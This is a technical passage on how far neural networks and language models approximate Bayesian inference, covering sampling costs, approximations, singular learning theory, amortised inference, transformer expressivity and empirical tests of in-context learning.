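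If each sample needs 10,000 leapfrog steps, a seventh of the number used on CIFAR-10, then 100 samples require a million times as much computation as the training run, or 6 × 10^30 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimated in 2025 that xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations. The 100 samples would take about 12,000 times as many. Grok 4's was the largest estimate Epoch AI had published at the time, though later runs may well have used more. Repeating the 60 million passes of the CIFAR-10 experiment would take about 700,000 times as many operations as training Grok 4.

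Even these estimates are probably too low. In the idealised case of independent weights, the number of leapfrog steps grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, so a network with 10^11 weights needs about 25 times as many steps as one with 270,000. Storing 100 samples of the larger network at two bytes per weight takes 20 terabytes, and every prediction requires running 100 networks instead of one.

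### Cheaper substitutes

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network, measures how sharply U curves upwards around its weights, and fits a bell curve with the same curvature. It covers only that one valley of U, and can be inaccurate even there. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), raising a and lowering b by the same small amount t changes their product by only t². Only the prior contributes curvature in that direction, so the fitted bell curve stretches far along a straight line while the true ridge bends away. For a network with 10^11 weights, the full table of curvatures has 10^22 entries, so users keep only the diagonal or small blocks, or treat most of the weights as fixed. In 2023, Adam Yang and colleagues applied the method to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, but only to the much smaller set of weights they had added for fine-tuning.

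Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simple distribution and the posterior. This divergence is the difference between their log-probabilities, averaged over the simple distribution. The evidence again enters only as a constant, so the method can ignore it. Because the divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, the fit tends to cover one valley and understate the uncertainty. In 2024, Yuesong Shen and colleagues used a variational method to train GPT-2 language models with hundreds of millions of weights from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation as a standard optimiser.

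Independent bell curves cannot represent a ridge on which b must fall as a rises. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) argues that the effect of this limitation depends on the network. With three sufficiently wide layers, and under otherwise mild assumptions, independent weights can produce any distribution of forecasts, because the layers combine simple randomness into complicated randomness. He finds a different problem in fitting the bell curves. Samples from many independent bell curves almost all lie in a thin shell around the centre, which he compares to a soap bubble. For a million weights of unit spread, the distance from the centre is about 1,000, give or take less than 1. Gradients estimated from such scattered samples are very noisy, so an approximation that looks principled can still fail because it is hard to optimise.

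An ensemble omits most of the Bayesian calculation. It trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their forecasts equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each network. Unlike the Laplace approximation, it reaches separate valleys, but it ignores the spread within each one. Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. Izmailov and colleagues found that the forecasts of ensembles were about as close to those of HMC as the forecasts of a standard Langevin sampler were, and closer than those of variational inference.

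Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, the Langevin sampler in that comparison, adds random noise to ordinary training. *BayesDLL* (2023) gives the update as

new w = w + (η/2) × gradient of [log prior + (N/B) × log likelihood of the batch] + √η × random noise

where η is the step size, N the number of training examples and B the number in the batch. The factor N/B scales the batch up to stand for the full dataset. Each step costs about the same as a step of ordinary training. What goes is HMC's energy test, so the errors from finite steps and random batches stay in the samples. The method also moves slowly from valley to valley.

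Recent work mostly accepts this last limitation and samples around one trained solution, w*. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a bell curve centred on w* as the prior, which keeps the samples nearby. The resulting "local posterior" describes which changes to the trained network leave its fit intact, but not how much probability lies elsewhere.

According to *From Global to Local* (2025), researchers had used such sampling to study language models with up to 100 million weights. In the same year, Philipp Kreer and colleagues used it to trace the influence of individual training examples in networks with billions of weights. The larger applications of all these methods cover only a neighbourhood, a simplified shape or a small subset of the weights, so none of them samples the full posterior of a large language model.

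### Does ordinary training already sample the posterior?

The Langevin update closely resembles stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches and so already has noise from the differences between batches. With a constant step size, SGD moves toward a minimum and then keeps fluctuating around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats these fluctuations as a distribution and shows how to choose settings that bring it close to the posterior around that minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the match would be exact only if the noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Real gradient noise varies with both direction and location. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes SGD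 as sampling a tempered posterior, with a temperature that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. When every batch contains the full dataset, the temperature is zero and the weights move downhill to a minimum.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions instead of weights. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then recorded its answers on 100 further images. They counted each pattern of 100 answers as one function, so 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions agreed with the training data.

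To see how often training finds each function, they trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run once the network made no errors on the training set. The Bayesian probability of a function is how often it would appear if one picked weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data. Sampling this way would take far too many attempts, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes how very wide networks with random weights behave and allows direct sampling from the posterior when the training loss is squared error.

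The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, over a range in which the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though often looser, agreement for other optimisers and for clothing photographs, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that networks generalise well mainly because random weights already tend to produce simple functions, and that SGD mostly inherits this tendency.

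The experiment is strong evidence about small classifiers, but two networks that agree on 100 digits can differ on every other input. Its "posterior" was also an approximation for networks of infinite width. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the experiment needed a further approximation, and agreement was weaker. Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled networks of finite width, had found larger differences between Bayesian and ordinary training.

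Extending the result to language models is even harder to justify. Mingard and colleagues trained each network until it fitted every example, while a language model sees most of its text once and never reaches zero loss. There is little reason to think that training which stops so early samples from the long-run distribution that the theory describes.

Later theory has qualified the match even for small networks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, note that late in training, weights drift more slowly than they would under ordinary random noise. They model the weights as particles diffusing through porous rock. Under this model, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior that also depends on which regions it can reach. Training therefore rarely reaches some weights with high posterior probability, because no easy path leads to them. Their derivation assumes large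 batches and roughly uniform diffusion within each region.

### What singular learning theory adds

If SGD and the posterior favour similar functions, the likely reason is that those functions occupy more volume in weight space. Good solutions differ greatly in how far one can move the weights without spoiling the fit. In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the learning coefficient λ measures this. Around a given solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so a smaller λ means a larger volume when ε is small.

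With one weight and a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within ε = 0.0001 of the minimum run from −0.01 to 0.01, and λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is 1/4. Textbook statistics covers the w² case, in which the posterior narrows to a bell curve and every weight adds 1/2 to λ. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that their loss is flatter than w² in some directions, or entirely flat.

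For n training examples, the theory gives the approximate cost of a region of weights as

minus log evidence ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

and the posterior concentrates where this cost is lowest. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but a λ that is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, A pays 10 more for its errors and saves about 35 on λ, so the posterior prefers A. With 10,000 examples, A pays 100 more and saves only 46, and the preference has switched to B. Bayesian learning can thus proceed in sudden jumps from simple, rough solutions to complicated, accurate ones.

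Most results in the theory apply to Bayesian inference, and the weights that SGD finds need not be the most probable ones under the posterior, as *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to the stages seen in SGD training as conjectural. The evidence for a link is that estimates of λ often change at the points in training where a network's behaviour changes. This correlation makes λ a useful measurement, but it does not show that training weighs solutions as the posterior does.

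Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a possible mechanism. Suppose the loss is x⁴ × y², which is zero along both axes but rises more gently away from the y-axis (where x is zero) than away from the x-axis. His rough calculation for noisy gradient descent with very small steps shows that weights starting on the x-axis drift along it to the y-axis, then stay on the y-axis permanently. For a general class of losses, he derives equations that describe the same drift towards solutions with smaller λ.

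The result covers only smooth losses and noise of equal strength in all directions. The smoothness condition excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, a function with a kink at zero. Larsson has not yet proved that training converges to the motion his equations describe. A drift towards roomy solutions is also not enough for sampling, which requires visiting each region in the right proportion.

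Even with a perfect sampler, a training run would produce only one draw from the posterior. In the two-coin example, one draw is either the biased coin or the fair one, so it forecasts heads with probability 0.8 or 0.5, while the posterior predictive probability is 0.686. A single draw matches the posterior predictive only where nearly all the probable weights make the same forecast. That may be true for common sentences, where a large corpus leaves little doubt. On questions that the corpus leaves open, a single network gives one answer among several, unless it has learned to represent the uncertainty in its output, as the network trained on many sequences of tosses did.

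## How can a network approximate Bayesian answers without computing the posterior?

The network trained on sequences from the two-coin drawer gives the Bayesian forecast even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. It learns this from training because the log loss is the sum of a part that no forecaster can avoid and a part that measures how far the forecast is from the Bayesian answer.

### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

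Suppose a program makes training sequences by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then drawing data from that hypothesis. Take all the sequences that begin with the same data D. The fraction of them that continue with x is P(x | D), the posterior predictive. If the network's forecast is q(x | D), its average log loss on the next item is

loss after D = −(the sum of P(x | D) × ln q(x | D) over every x)

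Adding and subtracting the same sum with ln P(x | D) in place of ln q(x | D) gives

loss after D = −(the sum of P(x | D) × ln P(x | D)) + the sum of P(x | D) × ln [P(x | D) / q(x | D)]

The first term doesn't contain q, so no change to the network can reduce it. It is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree on every x. Averaging over all beginnings D gives

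expected log loss = irreducible term + average divergence from the posterior predictive

The best possible predictor therefore gives Bayesian answers, however it computes them. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a theorem John Aitchison proved in 1975.

Very different mechanisms can reach the same optimum. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, show that a single unit can compute an exact posterior when the clues are independent. For four tosses from the drawer, the unit multiplies each toss (1 or 0) by 1.386, adds the results to −3.665, and puts the total s through the function 1 / (1 + e^−s). After 1, 1, 1, 0 the total is 0.49 and the output is 0.621, the exact posterior of the biased coin. A lookup table with sixteen entries, one for each sequence of four tosses, would give the same forecasts,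 and therefore the same log loss, without containing anything that corresponds to a coin.

The result has three conditions. One is that the network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive for every input. Binz and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, since a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function. Another is that training finds the best weights. They know of no theorem that guarantees this, although similar training often gets close in practice.

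The last condition is that the inputs in use resemble those in training. The divergence is an average over training inputs, so an input that never occurs in training contributes nothing, and a rare one contributes very little. If the network's loss is 5 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms) too high on an input that occurs once in a billion, its expected loss rises by only 0.000000005, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to correct the error.

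For a language model, the prior is implicit in whatever process produced the documents, and nobody chooses it. The corpus is finite and hardly any long passage occurs in it twice, so a network could reach the lowest loss on the corpus by memorising it and giving every next word a probability of 1. The formula above is about new text from the same source, so it describes a trained language model only to the extent that low loss on the corpus carries over to text the model has not seen.

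### Where the remaining error comes from

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has to be run again for each new dataset. Amortised inference does most of the computation once, during training, and then uses a fixed amount for each question. It also introduces a new kind of error, as a network that keeps only the last two tosses illustrates.

After 1, 1, 1, 0, this network has only "1, 0" to go on. Its best forecast is the posterior predictive for those two tosses, which is 0.617 instead of 0.686. The average log loss after this sequence rises from 0.622 to 0.632, so the short memory costs about 0.010 nats. The same output has to serve every sequence that ends in 1, 0:

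| Tosses so far | Share of sequences ending in 1, 0 | Exact forecast | Two-toss forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 17% | 0.528 | 0.617 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0 | 43% | 0.587 | 0.617 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 40% | 0.686 | 0.617 |

The value 0.617 is the average of the exact forecasts, weighted by these shares. The network loses about 0.007 nats on average across all sixteen possible sequences.

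Griffiths and colleagues separate the error in the chosen form of approximation from the error of the network that learns to produce it. If one also separates out unfinished training, the error on any input has three parts:

- **Limited capacity** is the error that would remain even if one tuned the weights for that input alone. If a network could output only multiples of 0.1, its best answer after 1, 1, 1, 0 would be 0.7.
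- **The amortisation gap** is the extra error from using the same weights for every input. One could tune the two-toss network to output 0.686 after 1, 1, 1, 0, but it would then do worse on the other sequences ending in 1, 0. Its whole loss of 0.010 nats is therefore amortisation gap, although a larger memory would close it.
- **Incomplete training** is the difference between the weights that training reached and the best shared weights. If training stopped while the output after "1, 0" was still 0.600, this would add about 0.0006 nats, averaged over the sequences in the table.

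A network with limited capacity approximates Bayesian answers best for common inputs. In a study that Griffiths and colleagues describe, Ishita Dasgupta and co-workers trained a network with only two hidden units to carry out Bayesian updates, and it did much better on the kinds of problem that had been common in training. People similarly reason better about realistic probabilities than about strange ones, whereas a general-purpose inference engine would handle both equally well.

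### Training on simulated datasets

Prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs, use amortised inference deliberately. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, train them by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, such as a random smooth curve.
2. Draw a dataset from that hypothesis.
3. Hide some of the answers in the dataset.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss on the hidden answers, given the rest.

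After training, the weights stay fixed. A user gives the network a real dataset and a new input, and the network outputs a prediction. Neither training nor prediction requires calculating a likelihood or a posterior. The method needs only a program that samples from the prior, which is often easier than inference, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product.

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes with known settings, for which a formula gives the exact answer. The PFN's forecasts and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as it trained on more datasets. When the settings were unknown and no formula was available, the PFN had a lower loss than the two standard approximations. It was also 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian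 Monte Carlo. These comparisons exclude the time spent training the PFN.

PFNs have since become practical tools for tabular data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes two of them, TabPFN and TabICL, as the current frontier for learning from labelled tables, and reports that such networks are trained on millions of simulated tasks. TabPFN's training tables come from randomly generated systems of causes and effects, which, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026), imitate the irregularities of real data. Other networks output samples from the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that Reuter and colleagues found these samples often come close to high-quality Monte Carlo samples.

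The main weakness of PFNs is their dependence on the prior. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a PFN works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the simulated ones. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise links TabPFN's uncertainty estimates to the designed prior. PFNs match Gaussian process posteriors almost perfectly, but exact inference was already feasible there, so this result doesn't show that they can match every posterior. For instance, training a PFN on products labeled with their correct prime factors would not by itself give it a fast way to factor new products.

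### Training from a formula

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, suit problems in which one can score any given hypothesis but has no sample of correct answers to learn from. The network writes out a hypothesis piece by piece, and its probability of writing h, called q(h), is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. Training tries to make q(h) proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If there is only one order in which to write each hypothesis, a common training rule penalises

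(ln Z + ln q(h) − ln [P(h) × P(D | h)])²

where Z is an extra number that training adjusts along with the weights. If the penalty is zero for every h, then Z × q(h) always equals P(h) × P(D | h). Since the values of q(h) sum to 1, Z must be the evidence and q(h) the posterior. Nobody has to add up the sum.

In the two-coin example, the prior times the likelihood is 0.0512 for the biased coin and 0.03125 for the fair one. The penalty is zero for both coins only if Z is their sum, 0.08245, and the network picks the biased coin with probability 0.621.

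Bengio and colleagues propose such training for the Scientist AI, partly because it has this unique solution and partly because the network generates its own training examples, so accuracy can keep improving with more computation even when the real data run out. In 2025, they acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading language models.

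A GFlowNet can learn only from hypotheses that it tries. Suppose the network always picks the biased coin and Z has settled at 0.0512. The penalty for the biased coin is then zero. If training scores only the hypotheses that the network proposes, it never scores the fair coin and never reveals the error. The network would forecast heads with probability 0.8, like the forecaster who picked the better-fitting coin.

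Bengio and colleagues illustrate this "missed mode" problem with a landscape in which each position is a theory and the altitude is its probability. A blind climber with only an altimeter has to find all the mountains. The climber can guess where to look from the mountains already climbed, but would have to visit every spot to be sure of missing none. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues would give the system all existing scientific theories to score. This keeps the system from overlooking those theories, but it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

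A milder failure occurs when the network finds the right peak of the posterior but gets its shape slightly wrong. For this case, they suggest estimating the network's errors and putting confidence intervals around its probabilities. They call this doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation would reduce it, even without new data. The intervals are likely to be much less reliable for a peak that the network has never reached.

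PFNs are less exposed to this problem because their sampling program draws each hypothesis with its prior probability, and log loss heavily penalises assigning near-zero probability to something that happens. But a hypothesis with a prior probability of 10^−12 will probably never come up in a training run of a few million datasets.

### What one forward pass can compute

Capacity also limits which calculations a network can carry out. Almost all large language models are transformers, which process their input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input means more work in each layer but not more layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another in a single run through the layers, called a forward pass, stays the same.

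Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that circuits of threshold gates can do everything a transformer's forward pass does, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. The circuits have constant depth, and their number of gates grows polynomially with the input's length. The problems that such circuits solve form the class TC⁰, which includes multiplication and sorting but probably not every problem in P.

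A transformer may be unable to solve even an easy inference problem in one forward pass. Suppose a story begins with a ball under one of five cups, describes a long series of swaps between cups, and ends with someone lifting the cup that hides the ball. A left-to-right calculation can identify this cup exactly by keeping track of where the ball is, and the posterior puts all its weight on that cup. But no transformer can track the ball in one forward pass for stories of every length, unless two circuit classes that most experts believe to be different are the same.

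Merrill and Sabharwal list harder problems that are further out of reach, including deciding whether a logical formula has a solution and computing the permanent. For a table of zeros and ones, the permanent is the number of ways to pair off two groups, such as workers and the jobs they can do. Computing it is #P-complete, and Bayesian inference can require it. If someone assigns n workers to n jobs at random and we observe that everyone can do their job, the evidence, or the probability of that observation, is the permanent divided by the number of possible assignments.

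Most of these exclusions rest on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that whether TC⁰ equals P is still an open question. The permanent is an exception. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC⁰, and Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) places transformers inside that version, even at much higher precision than is practical.

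All these bounds apply to sufficiently long inputs and mostly to exact answers. A large transformer may well solve every short instance that people actually give it.

### What chain of thought adds

Most current language models can write intermediate text before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Each new token requires another forward pass, which can use all the text so far. In the story of the cups, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to work out only one swap.

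*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only logarithmically with input length, it adds little. Linear growth is enough for problems like the cups, and with polynomial growth, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The proofs that chain of thought adds this power assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is practical.

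Chain of thought also helps with the amortisation gap, since it applies computation to the specific question being answered. Bengio and colleagues propose using it for this by training the system to look for short explanations that make its answer more certain.

But a model whose chain of thought has polynomial length can solve only problems in P, so the hardness theorems for exact inference in Bayesian networks still apply to it, as does Dagum and Luby's limit on approximate inference. A model could in principle work through all 2^300 combinations of 300 unknowns, but it would have to write at least 2^300 tokens.

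A long training run cannot always work out the hard answers in advance and store them in the weights. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that there are distributions over text that a model predicting each symbol in polynomial time cannot match, unless its number of weights grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. This holds however much data and computation go into training.

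Even when a model's next-word forecasts take little computation, other questions about it can be intractable. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a text of 20 words, the exact answer is a sum over about 2 × 10^89 texts. Sampling gives a good estimate if the ending is common, but is much less useful for finding which openings lead to a rare ending. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result. Suppose we take a model whose forecasts are easy to compute and keep only the texts that pass some easy test, such as containing a correct solution to a logic problem. If P does not equal NP, then for some such models and tests, no polynomial-time next-word model can produce exactly the texts that pass.

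Even for a network with limited computation, low log loss can make generated text hard to distinguish from real text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers tests for telling the two apart using k consecutive tokens. If a test labels the model's text fake more often than real text, by a margin a, one can use the test to adjust the model's forecasts and lower the loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. With a margin of 0.1 and ten tokens, that is 0.00025 nats. So if a slightly larger network could not achieve a noticeably lower loss, no small test can distinguish the model's text from real text.

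The proof applies to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss. The result is consistent with the hardness of factoring. A small test can check whether two primes multiply to a given number, but the running time the theorem allows grows exponentially with k, which is enough time to find the factors by trial and error.

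### Why limited computation favours cheap theories

A short theory can still take a lot of computation to use. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can compute perfect play, and even strong play takes a large network. The equations of quantum physics are also compact, but an exact description of just 300 two-state particles generally takes about 2^300 numbers. Bengio and colleagues use the quantum example to explain why an approximate Bayesian system would end up relying on chemistry.

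A theory about the world leaves most details unstated, so its exact likelihood requires a sum over all the possible values of those details, which the network has to estimate. If the theory gives high probability to only a few configurations that are hard to find, a network with limited computation will miss some of them and estimate the likelihood as too low. The theory then loses posterior probability because its likelihood is hard to compute, even if the theory is correct.

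Suppose the exact log loss on some measurements of large molecules is 100 nats under quantum physics and 110 nats under a chemical theory. With equal priors, the exact posterior favours quantum physics by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose also that the network can't carry out the quantum calculation properly, and estimates the losses as 130 nats for quantum physics and 112 nats for the chemical theory. Its approximate posterior then favours the chemical theory by a factor of e^18, or about 66 million.

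Which theory works best depends on the domain and the available computation. The network can use physics directly for a hydrogen atom, but it needs the approximations of chemistry for a protein. For a whole cell, it needs concepts from biology that don't describe individual electrons. With more computation, it can apply the more detailed theories to larger systems, but not necessarily much larger ones. If each extra particle doubles the work, ten times as much computation allows for only about three more particles.

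Ordinary next-word training probably has a similar effect, since a network with limited capacity lowers its loss most by learning rules that take little capacity and apply often. For example, the rule "carbon forms four bonds" is right for most molecules that people write about, but not for carbon monoxide, in which carbon forms three. If the training text mentions carbon monoxide often enough, the network can learn the exception. When an exception hardly ever comes up, the network can keep applying the wrong rule to it with almost no increase in log loss.

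## How close to Bayesian are trained transformers when they are measured?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for ordinary text, so nobody can measure how far a language model's forecasts are from it. Researchers instead train a network on small artificial tasks with known exact answers and compare its predictions with those answers. With large language models, they test for properties that a Bayesian forecaster should have, or look inside the network for the calculation that produced an answer.

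Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a network picks up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A language model does this when it completes "big: small, hot: cold, tall:" with "short". In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, training gives the network a prior over tasks, the examples in the prompt are the data, and the output approximates the posterior predictive distribution.

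### Coins and slot machines

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks (LSTMs, not transformers) on fourteen tasks. In ten, the network forecast the next observation, such as a coin toss or a draw from a bell curve with an unknown centre. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Every episode lasted 20 steps and used newly drawn settings. The exact Bayesian solution takes little computation in all fourteen tasks, and the trained networks behaved almost identically to it.

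Mikulik and colleagues also compared the recurrent network's internal states with those of the exact solution, which for coin tosses needs only two counters, one for heads and one for tails. They trained a separate network to translate the exact solution's state into the recurrent network's memory, and the translated memory still produced the right outputs. Translation in the other direction also worked. The outputs computed from translated states are more informative than the match between the states themselves, because the memory of an untrained network often matched about as well. An untrained network that retains its inputs in some form also retains the counts.

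### Which prior does the network use?

A network trained only on tosses from the two-coin drawer could learn either of two Bayesian calculations. A memorising predictor averages over the two coins in the drawer, while a generalising predictor averages over coins of every possible bias, with a flat prior. After 1, 1, 1, 0, their probabilities for heads are 0.686 and 0.667, which are hard to tell apart. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the memorising predictor gives 0.50, because a fair coin explains the tosses far better than the drawer's other coin does, and the generalising predictor gives 0.60. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on tosses from the drawer, but the higher loss on a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

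Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks to see which calculation a transformer learns. Each task was a hidden list of eight multipliers. Each example had eight random inputs and a target equal to the sum of the inputs times their multipliers, plus noise. The network predicted each target from the examples before it, up to 16 in total. Of the two reference calculations, the memorising one averages over the lists that appeared in training, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The generalising one is ridge regression, the exact Bayesian answer when the multipliers come from a bell curve.

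With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely tracked that of the memorising reference, so it did well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising reference did. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks brought its forecasts closer to the memorising reference. Above the threshold, more examples brought them closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore call this learning non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks.

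But the same forecasts are close to Bayesian under the broader prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict which prior a transformer will behave as if it had. They model its forecast as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising forecasts, with weights that depend on

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × loss advantage − extra complexity

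where N is the number of training steps and the loss advantage is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. To measure complexity, they compress the code and data that each predictor needs, then raise the compressed length to a fitted power β. A memorising predictor for 32,768 of the regression tasks has to store 262,144 multipliers, while ridge regression is a short formula. The formula therefore favours generalising early in training. As N grows, the loss advantage can overcome the complexity penalty, but this happens slowly. If α is 0.5, four times as much training only doubles the first term.

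After fitting α, β and γ for each kind of task, Wurgaft and colleagues closely predicted the transformers' forecasts, even under conditions left out of the fitting. On average, their fitted model explained 97% of the variance in the regression forecasts. Its agreement with the transformers was 0.92 on a classification task, and the rank correlation was 0.97 on a task of drawing coloured balls from urns. Wider networks memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' findings, because in the urn task even transformers trained on many urns gradually shifted towards memorising as training went on.

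Many forecasters can count as Bayesian if the prior is chosen after seeing their behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues partly avoid this problem by predicting behaviour in new conditions with only three fitted parameters. But their model describes the transformer's outputs on familiar tasks without using its weights, so it does not show that the transformer carries out two Bayesian calculations and averages them.

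*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Its four reference predictors either memorise or generalise, and count either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. During training, the network's loss levels off near the losses of some of these predictors in turn. A network may therefore first match a Bayesian predictor that ignores the order of the states, and later one that uses it.

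### Tracking a hidden state

In other tasks, the unknown changes as the data arrive. For example, a machine might print 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeat. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position in the cycle. If the first bit they see is 1, the probabilities that it came from each position become 0 for the fixed 0, 2/3 for the fixed 1 and 1/3 for the random bit. This list of probabilities over the machine's hidden states is called a belief state.

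A belief state contains more information than the forecast for the next bit. After 0, 1 the observer can be certain that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. After 1, 0 the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the chance that the bit after it is 1 is zero in the first case and 75% in the second.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on the output of such machines and looked for the belief states in the residual stream. This is the list of numbers that a transformer carries from layer to layer for each token, with each layer adding its results to the list. One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers at the last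 layer to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

Mess3 is a limited test because its next-symbol forecasts already distinguish the belief states. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a machine that prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. When they combined activations from all the layers, and only then, distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states well (R² of 0.95). They matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² of 0.31). The network therefore retains information that it doesn't need to predict the next symbol. However,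 a linear map from activations to belief states cannot by itself show that the network uses this information, or that it computed the information by applying Bayes' rule one symbol at a time.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measures how closely a network's uncertainty follows the exact posterior. In one task, the network sees pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 items, and the exact forecast for a new item gives equal probability to each partner not yet taken. In another, it reads a description of the probabilities of a machine with five hidden states, then tracks the machine. Each sequence has a new matching or machine, so memorising old ones does not help. The error is the average difference in entropy, a forecast's uncertainty in bits, between the network's forecast and the exact one.

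A transformer with 2.7 million weights had an error of 0.003 bits on the matchings. Another of about the same size had an error of 0.000075 bits on the hidden states for sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. Agarwal and colleagues call this exact Bayesian inference. But the transformer they used to compare architectures, also of about this size, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden states, around 650 times as large. They attribute the smaller error to a model optimised for the task, so a transformer of this size does not reliably reach such precision.

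| Architecture | Error on matchings (bits) | Error on hidden states (bits) | Correct recall of stored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

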